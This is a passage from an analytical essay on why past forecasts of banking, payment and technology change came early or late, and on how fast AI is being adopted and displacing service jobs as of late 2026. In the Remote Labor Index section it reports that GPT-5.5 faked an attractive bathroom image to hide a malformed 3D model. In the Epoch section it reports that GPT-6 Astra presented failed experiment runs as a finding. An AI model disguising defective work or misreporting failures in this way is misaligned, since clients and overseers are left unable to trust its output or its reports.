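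If people mostly remember the forecasts that came true late, they can greatly overestimate the average delay. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 40 came true 15 years late, 40 came true on time, and 20 came true 10 years early. The average delay was four years. If people remember half of the late forecasts but only one in twenty of the others, they remember 20 late ones, two punctual ones and one early one, with an average delay of nearly 13 years.

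Selecting examples can also create the opposite bias. Muehlhauser notes that writers list a few prescient forecasts or a few bad failures depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Someone who read only quotations from people who doubted the car or the home computer would conclude that every forecast should be bolder.

### Travel agents and video shops

Some services did lose most of their staff or shops to online competitors. The United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, according to Brookings, and by 2019 more than four in five of those jobs had disappeared, an average fall of at least 5.4% a year.

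Video rental shops disappeared faster. Blockbuster, the largest chain, had about 9,000 shops at its peak in 2004. It filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and closed its last 300 or so company-owned American shops around the start of 2014, leaving a few dozen franchises. Netflix had begun renting discs by post in 1998 and streaming films in 2007. Cable companies had tried to replace video shops earlier. Time Warner began a trial of films on demand in Orlando in 1994 and ended it in 1997. A forecaster who took the trial as a sign that video shops would soon close would have been right about the closures but about fifteen years too early.

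Banks had several advantages that these businesses lacked. Travel agents, for example, sold other companies' tickets for a commission. American airlines began capping those commissions in 1995 and largely stopped paying them in 2002, when travellers could book on the airlines' own websites. A bank kept the customers who moved to its app and could close branches when it chose, whereas a travel agent immediately lost the sale when a customer booked directly with the airline.

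A video shop also earned money only when someone came in, while a branch could earn it from deposits that customers left alone for years. Films and bookings could travel entirely over the internet, but cash could not, and neither could cheques until the law accepted images of them and phones could take those images. Finally, a new competitor needed a licence to take insured deposits but not to rent out discs by post. So bank branches are a poor guide to services in which an outsider can offer the whole product online and keep the customer.

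Brookings drew a similar contrast in 2019, but thought branches and their staff were unlikely to be the next Blockbuster. Tellers and cash machines had worked side by side for so long, it argued, that they would probably continue to. But the number of American tellers fell by 28% between 2018 and 2025. Branches have held up much better, so the prediction was half right.

### Mobile phones and solar panels

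The best-known forecast that was too cautious concerns mobile phones. In the usual story, the consulting firm McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be only 900,000 users by 2000, and AT&T left the market.

Accounts disagree about the forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers that McKinsey is said to have given AT&T. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and says it was about American subscribers, of whom there were 109 million in 2000. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* describes it as a worldwide estimate, as The Economist had done in 1999. Windley's *Wayne Perry* (2004) reports a talk in which a wireless executive attributed the forecast to AT&T itself and put the figure at up to a million. McKinsey's report does not seem to be public. Without its wording, we can't tell whether 900,000 was meant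 for one country or the whole world, so the forecast can't be scored.

Better-documented forecasts were also far too low. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted that the United States would have over 2 million mobile phone subscribers by the end of the century. Fewer than 50,000 people had signed up when he made the forecast, and RCR Wireless, a trade publication, later wrote that his claim seemed boastful. The country had 5 million users in 1990 and nearly 110 million in 2000, according to census figures in InternetNews' *Wireless broadband changing face of telecom*. The number of users grew about 57% a year, compared with the roughly 24% Porter's forecast implied.

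Forecasters kept underestimating demand for cellular service even after their early forecasts had proved too low. *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (RCR Wireless, 1999) reports that people in the industry were joking about those forecasts by late 1993, when there were 13 million subscribers. Analysts that year expected 25 million by 1997. By February 1999 there were more than 60 million. Corner (2013), an Australian journalist, remembers the national telephone company and most pundits in Australia underestimating demand year after year.

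Early American estimates assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe to a mobile phone service. Forecasters set the S-curve's ceiling far too low, partly because they pictured a telephone fixed in a car. They could not yet foresee the small, cheap handsets that would raise it.

Mobile phones were slow to displace landlines. According to Windley's notes, the number of American landlines fell in 2001 for the first time since the Depression, about 18 years after the first commercial mobile service. Horses are a more extreme case. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that people expected railways to make horses redundant, but Britain's horse population did not peak until 1905, because horses were needed to carry goods to and from stations. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated how quickly people would adopt a technology while greatly overestimating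 how quickly it would displace the old one.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the same kind of error as Porter in its projections for solar power. In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, it projected that the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around January 2015 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Capacity was about 40 gigawatts in 2010, so the projection implied growth of 11% a year, but the actual rate was over 31%. The IEA calls such projections scenarios because they depend on the policies governments have announced. Still, it repeated the error for years, projecting that new installations would level off while falling prices kept increasing them.

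### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Researchers can avoid choosing cases for their fame by scoring every forecast in a document, as Richard Albright's panel did with Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts for 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) explains the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "good". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The judges gave high marks to satellite broadcasts to the home and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

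Muehlhauser infers from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener expected 90% to 95% of the forecasts to come true. If he is right, they were badly overconfident, though the wording could be read differently.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, against half or fewer in every other field. The economist John Kay read the same forecasts in 1998 and argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

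Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found the same divide. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020, from five sources that included a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged how far each had come true. Forecasts about information technologies scored an average of 0.87 out of 1, while those about physical technologies such as guns and vehicles averaged 0.65.

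Kott and Perconti's test was easy to pass in one respect, because it counted a forecast as true if a working system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army used it widely. They chose this test since adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as technology. By the definitions used for branches and cash, they measured capability.

Success rates drop when forecasts also have to get the date right. Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as successful only if it missed the date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which is three years either way for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the study's forecasts of up to ten years met this standard, as did 14% of longer ones.

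Carie Mullins, who also worked on that study, applied the same rule to long-range forecasts in a report for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Of the 423 forecasts, 152 (36%) succeeded, and the rate for technology forecasts was 37%. Open Philanthropy had picked the source documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may be why these forecasts did better than Fye's long-range ones. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the report, does not find that baseline convincing. Forecasts made by extending a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for those made by collecting experts' opinions.

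### Do the errors lean early or late?

Mullins agreed with Fye et al. that forecasters are as likely to expect an event too late as too early. But researchers can measure a timing error only if the event has happened. Mullins counted 423 events, of which 236 had occurred. The other 187 had no date, so they were left out of the average. Some of them were forecasts of a quantity, such as a country's income, which can be wrong without being late. Many others were forecasts of things that had not arrived, and if those count as late, forecasters tended to expect change too soon.

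Of the 58 expert technology forecasts, 19 came true, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The other 39 had not come true.

A study that starts with old forecasts also leaves out developments nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since a country that fails to foresee a weapon may be caught unprepared. Manufacturing forecasts erred in both directions. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that American factories were slower than expected to link their machines into integrated systems in the 1980s, but adopted the internet much faster than expected in the 1990s.

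Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way. Predictions about the effects of a technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. This may be the most useful result for forecasts about branches, paper and cash, since "customers will bank by computer" is a prediction about a technology, while "half the branches will close" is a prediction about its effects. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so betting on the status quo was no safer.

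### Why two reviewers of futurists disagree

Two reviews of well-known futurists reach opposite conclusions. Dan Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing them himself. He found that 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. He concluded that every futurist on the list whose record he could judge had done poorly. He also scored people he remembered as good forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%, but he acknowledges that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison.

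Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, assessed predictions by three science fiction writers in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, and Robert Heinlein got closer to 35%. Karnofsky thought this was fine for detailed predictions made 30 to 50 years ahead. He also thought the writers had taken less care than people who forecast AI today.

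They were judging different people, but how they marked the predictions matters at least as much. A widely repeated claim is that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions (127 of 147) were correct or nearly correct. Luu marked the list cited for that claim and got 7%. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, adds that Karnofsky's milder view of Kurzweil relied on two earlier analyses.

Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful than the percentages. Kurzweil expected nearly every trend to accelerate. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He thought it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but in the United States the gain was about 0.2 years. The people Luu rated highly knew their own field in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes.

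### AI capability: too early, then too slow

Early forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years after that deadline.

Recent panels have mostly made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering.

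In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, two groups forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' central estimate was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. One outcome isn't enough to show that a 2.3% forecast was badly calibrated, but across four AI questions in the tournament, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of only about 10%.

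By late 2026 AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics, which goes well beyond either test. All these questions were about what a system could do under test conditions, not how many people would use it or whose work it would replace.

### How much correction do these cases justify?

In the table, "too fast" means the forecaster expected change sooner than it came, and "too slow" means change came sooner than forecast. The two cases without a dated forecast can't be scored, but leaving them out would hide the services that did collapse.

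| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of American branches close (1995) | 2005 | not yet | too fast, by over 20 years |
| A third of two British banks' branches close (early 1990s) | within 10 years | took the big banks about 14 | too fast, by about 4 years |
| 4,000 more British branches close (1999) | 2004 | about 2015 | too fast, by about 10 years |
| Businesses use less paper (1975) | 1980 | 2001, per American office worker | too fast, by 21 years |
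| Cards almost replace cheques and cash (1966) | 1980 | not yet | too fast, by over 45 years |
| Cash falls to 16% of British payments (2018) | 2027 | 2021 | too slow, by 6 years |
| 2 million American mobile subscribers (1984) | 2000 | before or during 1990 | too slow, by at least 10 years |
| 180 gigawatts of solar power (2010) | 2024 | 2015 | too slow, by 9 years |
| Computer is chess champion (1958) | 1968 | 1997 | too fast, by 29 years |
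| AI solves about half of MATH (2021) | 2025 | 2022 | too slow, by 3 years |
| AI reaches Olympiad gold standard (2022) | 2035 | 2025 | too slow, by 10 years |
| Travel agents: no dated forecast | – | over 80% of US jobs gone, 1990–2019 | – |
| Video rental: no dated forecast | – | largest chain collapsed, 2004–2014 | – |

The median of the eleven scored forecasts is about four years late, but almost none of them are close to that, so splitting them by type is more informative. The six about the displacement of branches, paper, cheques and cash have a median of about 15 years late, while the five about adoption or capability have a median of nine years early.

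Neither median is a proper estimate. The displacement cases all come from banking, payments and office paper, and several are here because they are famous. The mobile, solar and recent AI cases are here because change came faster than forecast. Two of the lateness figures are also minimums, which grow each year that the forecast remains unfulfilled.

These cases justify moving a forecast of displacement later when the old way has not yet begun to decline, the forecast rests mainly on what the new technology can do, and the firms that own the old outlets also control the new service. A delay of ten or twenty years would fit the record, with a wide margin on both sides. The cases don't justify delaying a forecast of capability or adoption, or one about a service that outsiders can take over, as Netflix did.

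The correction also weakens, and may reverse, once the decline is under way. UK Finance's projection for cash, the official projections for paper and the predictions that tellers would survive all came after the declines they concerned had begun, and all underestimated them. British consumer groups were an exception in 1999, when they predicted too many branch closures even though branches were already closing.

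## How widely is AI used in services, and what is forecast?

At the end of 2026, about a quarter of American firms use AI, and about half of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year. Companies have blamed AI for some 208,000 American layoffs in three and a half years, a small number in such a large labour market. Capability has grown much faster, with the best score on a test built from real freelance projects rising from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

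Most forecasts about AI and service jobs are for dates between 2027 and 2030, so nobody can check them yet. American firms have also forecast their own use of AI six months ahead, and they overestimated it in 2023 and underestimated it in 2026.

### A test made of paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI agents can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis.

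Each project has a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the two, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page from one of the two organisations behind the test.

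In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% in July 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, or about 99 projects. That was roughly twice the score of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

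Some of the rise in scores came from larger budgets and better tools. Each agent could spend at most $30 on a project at first, but by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts. A client would benefit from these changes too, so the higher scores are real, but they measure the whole set-up rather than the model alone.

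An agent that passes 15.8% of projects may still cost more than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional's work. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the same spending comes to about $360. The client would also have to work out which results were acceptable. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed more than twice as many projects from the newest models as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened its 3D model could see that it was malformed.

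The test's biggest limitation for a study of services is that it excludes physical work and work that involves dealing directly with a client, such as customer service and tutoring. Dealing with clients is nearly all that a bank teller or call-centre worker does. The projects also come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Hinchcliffe rightly warns against reading 41.3% as a share of jobs.

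Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff, but that every piece of work would still have been rejected or sent back. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a finding. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

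That result partly follows from the test's design, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. So a model can do more and more of Epoch's work while still failing every task left on the test.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The latest figure is 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which covers a Goldman Sachs report. Gallup asks employees instead. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which individuals report their own use. The Census Bureau paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees. The Stanford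 Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes use at home.

| Source and date | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | firms | AI in any business function | 25% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, winter 2025–26 | firms | AI in any business function | 18% |
| the same, weighted by employees | workers at firms that use AI | AI in any business function | 32% |
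| Allen, November 2025 | workers | generative AI for work | 41% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees | AI at work, daily | 16% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, May 2026 | individuals | generative AI, at work or at home | 62% |

Most American firms are tiny, and large ones use AI far more, which is why the 18% of firms that use AI could employ 32% of workers. Firm-level figures also don't measure how many workers use AI. An employee of a bank that uses AI may never use it, while an employee of a firm that reports no use may draft e-mails with a chatbot without telling the manager who fills in the Census form.

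The measured share of people using AI depends even more on how often they must use it to be counted. Gallup found that 53% use it at work at least a few times a year, but 16% use it daily. Daily use is growing quickly. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) put it at 10% a year earlier, when 45% used AI at least a few times a year. In finance, that broader share was already 58%.

The Census Bureau also changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function, as a Federal Reserve (2026) note explains. A shop that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could answer no before the change and yes after it. About 9% of firms reported using AI in mid-2025 under the old wording, so comparing that figure with today's 25% overstates the growth. Under the new wording, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December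 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and has since risen to 25%.

Surveys disagree on whether the use of generative AI at work is rising, and the disagreement remains unexplained. The Stanford lab notes that one recent survey found it falling, while Gallup and another team found it still rising towards half of workers.

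### Faster than the personal computer?

People adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point researchers could measure.

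It is less clear whether generative AI is spreading faster at work than the personal computer did. In an earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and concluded that it was spreading at work as fast as the personal computer had. In the published version, they put the share at 27% and concluded that generative AI was spreading faster.

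The comparison with early computers favors AI in one respect, because people had less reason to put off trying it. A household or firm that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine and learn to use it, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Redesigning a firm's work around AI still takes money and time, and these surveys don't measure how many firms have done that.

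### Agents that act for the customer

Customers can now send an AI agent to deal with a service for them. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported. A Dot can browse the web, send e-mails and buy things through the accounts its owner connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in about six weeks, according to the broadcaster CNA. That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many tasks Muse has completed.

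These agents matter for the history of branches because a bank can choose when to close a branch but not whether its customers use an agent. An agent that moved savings to the best rate every month would also weaken the loyalty of local savers, which has helped to keep branches worth running. No one has yet measured such an effect.

Agents also depend on other companies giving them access. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. Banks have stronger reasons to object, since someone must cover the loss when an agent sends money to the wrong person.

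### Jobs lost so far

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count omits jobs that companies stopped filling. In June Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, after allowing for jobs gained.

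The count may also be too high, since it relies on what companies say about themselves. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months, so the monthly figures probably depend on a few large announcements and on how fashionable it is to blame AI. Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work.

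Most firms that use AI report no job losses from it. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 2% of firms told the Census Bureau AI had reduced their headcount, and two thirds of those using it said it mainly helped people with their tasks. Goldman's economists do see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In October they added finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Industries that use more AI have slower payroll growth. But technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would produce some of the same pattern.

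Payroll records allow a better test, because researchers can compare workers of different ages in the same firm. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford did this in 2025 with data from ADP, a payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. A study from their lab in August 2026 estimated the shortfall at about 19%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

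Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found nothing comparable in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, to official records of pay and hours. By 2024 chatbots had changed neither, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies may not conflict, because the Danish one measured averages, which a drop in hiring of new graduates would barely change, and it ended before the recent gains in AI capability.

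The number of bank tellers in the United States barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while generative AI was spreading, so banks' use of AI had not yet noticeably reduced teller jobs.

Two companies that replaced service staff with AI publicly changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot. It reversed the decision a month later, after the staff union pointed out that calls were increasing, and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. These cases show that managers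 can misjudge what AI will do for them, but not how often, because firms that replace staff without trouble rarely make the news.

Freelancing is the one market where AI's capability can be compared with demand, because the Remote Labor Index draws its projects from Upwork. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes a shift in what clients ask for, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, and growth in AI projects is little evidence of whether other freelancers, such as illustrators, have lost commissions.

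Company accounts show little effect of AI so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from 39% in its 2025 survey. Its respondents lean towards large firms, which use AI most. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, found flat profit margins and flat revenue per worker after inflation at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Competition could explain the margins, since firms that all save money may pass the savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker would be harder to explain if AI were already replacing many people.

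### Forecasts that have come due

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months and later asks whether they do, which produces a series of dated forecasts that anyone can check. The 2023 and late 2025 rows come from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

| Forecast made | Firms' forecast for six months later | Result | Error |
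|---|---|---|---|
| third quarter of 2023 | share using AI grows by over a quarter | grew 14% | too fast |
| early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | none |
| late 2025 | over 20% | just over 21% | slight |
| spring 2026 | 22.7% | 25.0% | too slow |

Each manager was predicting only six months ahead and for only one firm, but the error in their forecasts changed direction as AI use took off. The error in forecasts for British cash also changed direction. Now 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI by the spring of 2027.

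In 2022 the technology advisory firm Gartner forecast that by 2026 AI would handle one in ten customer contacts at call centres, up from 1.6%, and would save $80 billion in labour costs that year. Although 2026 is nearly over, the forecast can't be checked because no official body counts automated calls. Many companies have probably passed one in ten. The $80 billion saving is much harder to believe, given the flat profits that large companies report.

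### Forecasts for 2027 and later

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 | sells AI models |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks that office workers do at a computer | August 2027 at the latest | sells AI to offices |
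| Gartner, March 2025 | AI agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person | 2029 | sells advice on technology |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | 35 European banks will shed more than 200,000 jobs, about a tenth of the total | 2030 | sells research to investors in banks |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | jobs for American customer service representatives will fall 5% from 2024 | 2034 | none |

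These forecasts differ widely in speed. Halving entry-level office jobs in five years means a fall of 12.9% a year, compared with 9.7% a year for British bank branches since 2015 and 3.8% a year for American bank tellers after 2011. Morgan Stanley's forecast works out at about 2% a year, slower than the 2.6% fall in European Union bank offices during 2025, so it could come true with hardly any help from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to fall by only 0.5% a year.

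Amodei told the news site Axios that the losses might come within one to five years, so the forecast period has begun and ends in May 2030. Unemployment in the United States was just over 4% when he spoke, and a rise to even 10% would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only that the losses "could" happen. He also has an unusual stake in it, because he sells the technology and wants governments to prepare for its effects, and a large number helps with both.

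Suleyman's forecast has the earliest deadline and will be the hardest to judge. "Most tasks" has no official count, and offices may not let AI do every task it can automate. The Remote Labor Index is a rough guide to capability, and its best score would have to keep rising quickly to pass 50% by August 2027. If the forecast is judged by actual use instead, the 16% of employees who now use AI daily is a long way from "fully automated".

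Gartner also forecasts that by 2027 half of the organisations planning to cut their customer service staff sharply because of AI will have dropped those plans. This fits with the 80% forecast for 2029 only if machines answer most of the easy questions while companies keep people for the rest. Much the same happened in banks, where cash machines took over simple transactions and tellers handled the rest.

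Goldman's economists expect AI to displace about one in 11 workers but give no date. They expect most of the layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have saved automation layoffs for downturns in the past (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). One in 11 is about 15 million Americans. At June's rate of 11,000 jobs a month, reaching that number would take more than a century, so the forecast depends on a sudden increase in the rate. Because the economists expect the layoffs to wait for a recession, low numbers in 2026 wouldn't show that they are wrong, and a long expansion would hide a mistaken forecast for years.

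The World Economic Forum, whose members are mostly large companies, expects a net gain of 89 million jobs worldwide by 2032, only 400,000 of them from AI, according to *Jobs & economy*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI. AI's net effect could be this small even if millions of people lost one job and millions found another, so this forecast and Goldman's could both come true.

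## Should past delays lengthen AI timelines?

Past delays should lengthen timelines for AI displacing service staff, but not timelines for what AI will be able to do. It is much clearer that the displacement dates should move later than how far they should move. For example, a forecast that AI will handle half of bank customers' contacts by 2030 would move to 2036 if it had the same proportional error as the 1995 forecast for British branches. The error in the office paper forecast would move the date to 2047, while the error in the British cash forecast would bring it forward to 2028.

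### The argument for longer timelines

People who use the history of branches, paper and cash to argue for longer AI timelines reason roughly like this:

1. Forecasts that electronic services would replace the old ones came true much later than predicted, or have not come true yet.
2. The main causes of delay (regulation, trust, demographics and missing complementary assets) lay outside the technology.
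3. AI in services faces the same causes.
4. Forecasts of AI deployment in services are therefore probably too early, and forecasters should lengthen them.

Past forecasts of displacement, such as online services replacing bank branches, tended to predict change too early, but forecasts of adoption and capability were more often too cautious. The famous failures also make the average delay look longer than it was. Past delays can therefore be a reason to lengthen a timeline for call centres losing half their staff, but not one for a model passing some test.

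The claim that the causes of delay lay outside the technology is about half right. British banks took more than twenty years to close half their branches, although the law barely restricted them, and fear of fraud now keeps very few people from banking digitally. Missing complementary assets caused more of the delay, and some of those were technology, such as a phone that could photograph a cheque. This supports the case for short AI timelines, because if banks were mostly waiting for better machines, the delay is weaker evidence of how customers will respond to a machine that works.

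However, a technology often looks finished to its promoters before anyone has tested it at scale, as checkless banking did to Dale Reistad in the 1960s. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar gap for AI. They distinguish new AI methods, such as language models, from the products firms build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. For example, a model that can explain a mortgage is a new method, but a bank has a product only when the model can also confirm who is calling, open the right file and change the repayment date.

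Whether AI faces the same four causes of delay has a different answer for each.

### Regulation: someone has to answer for the mistake

British regulators have so far kept people accountable for what a bank's AI does and largely left banks to decide how much work to give it. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, spent the first half of 2026 reviewing how AI will change personal finance. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, he expects services that people now use occasionally, with staff in charge, to become "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated" by 2030 and beyond. CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he found the existing rules broadly sound but likely to be strained as AI acts more independently.

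Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), adds that two central sets of rules will not change. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their parts of a firm, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers. An executive who lets AI answer a department's calls therefore remains accountable for what it tells people, which is a good reason to go slowly wherever a wrong answer could have serious consequences.

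The FCA also plans to review, within three to six months of the report, which activities fall under its rules. A bank's own assistant clearly does. It is less clear whether the rules cover a technology company's general assistant when it tells someone which savings account to open.

An EU directive that has applied since 19 June 2026 lets people buying a financial service online ask for a human before signing if the firm uses tools such as chatbots, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). The text from the Council of the European Union requires the firm to provide one free of charge, during business hours and in the language of the contract information. If there is a dispute, the firm must prove that it complied. Ireland put the directive into national law in 2026, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

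The right covers the sale and, after that, only justified cases, such as a renewal or serious difficulties. When a contract leads to a series of transactions, as a current account does, the directive's rules on explanations apply only to the initial agreement. A customer in Dublin can insist on a person before taking out a loan, but the directive gives no general right to one when a card payment fails. It also sets no minimum number of staff. A bank could let AI conduct 95 of every 100 sales conversations and still comply if people were available for the other five.

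Laws can also speed up adoption. Brookings credits part of the success of cash machines to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protected customers whose cards were stolen or misused. Schickling similarly says the 2000 law on electronic signatures helped banks offer fully digital services. A rule on who pays when an AI agent sends money to the wrong person might speed up the adoption of agents. Until there is one, each bank has to guess how much it would lose from such mistakes.

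### Trust and age

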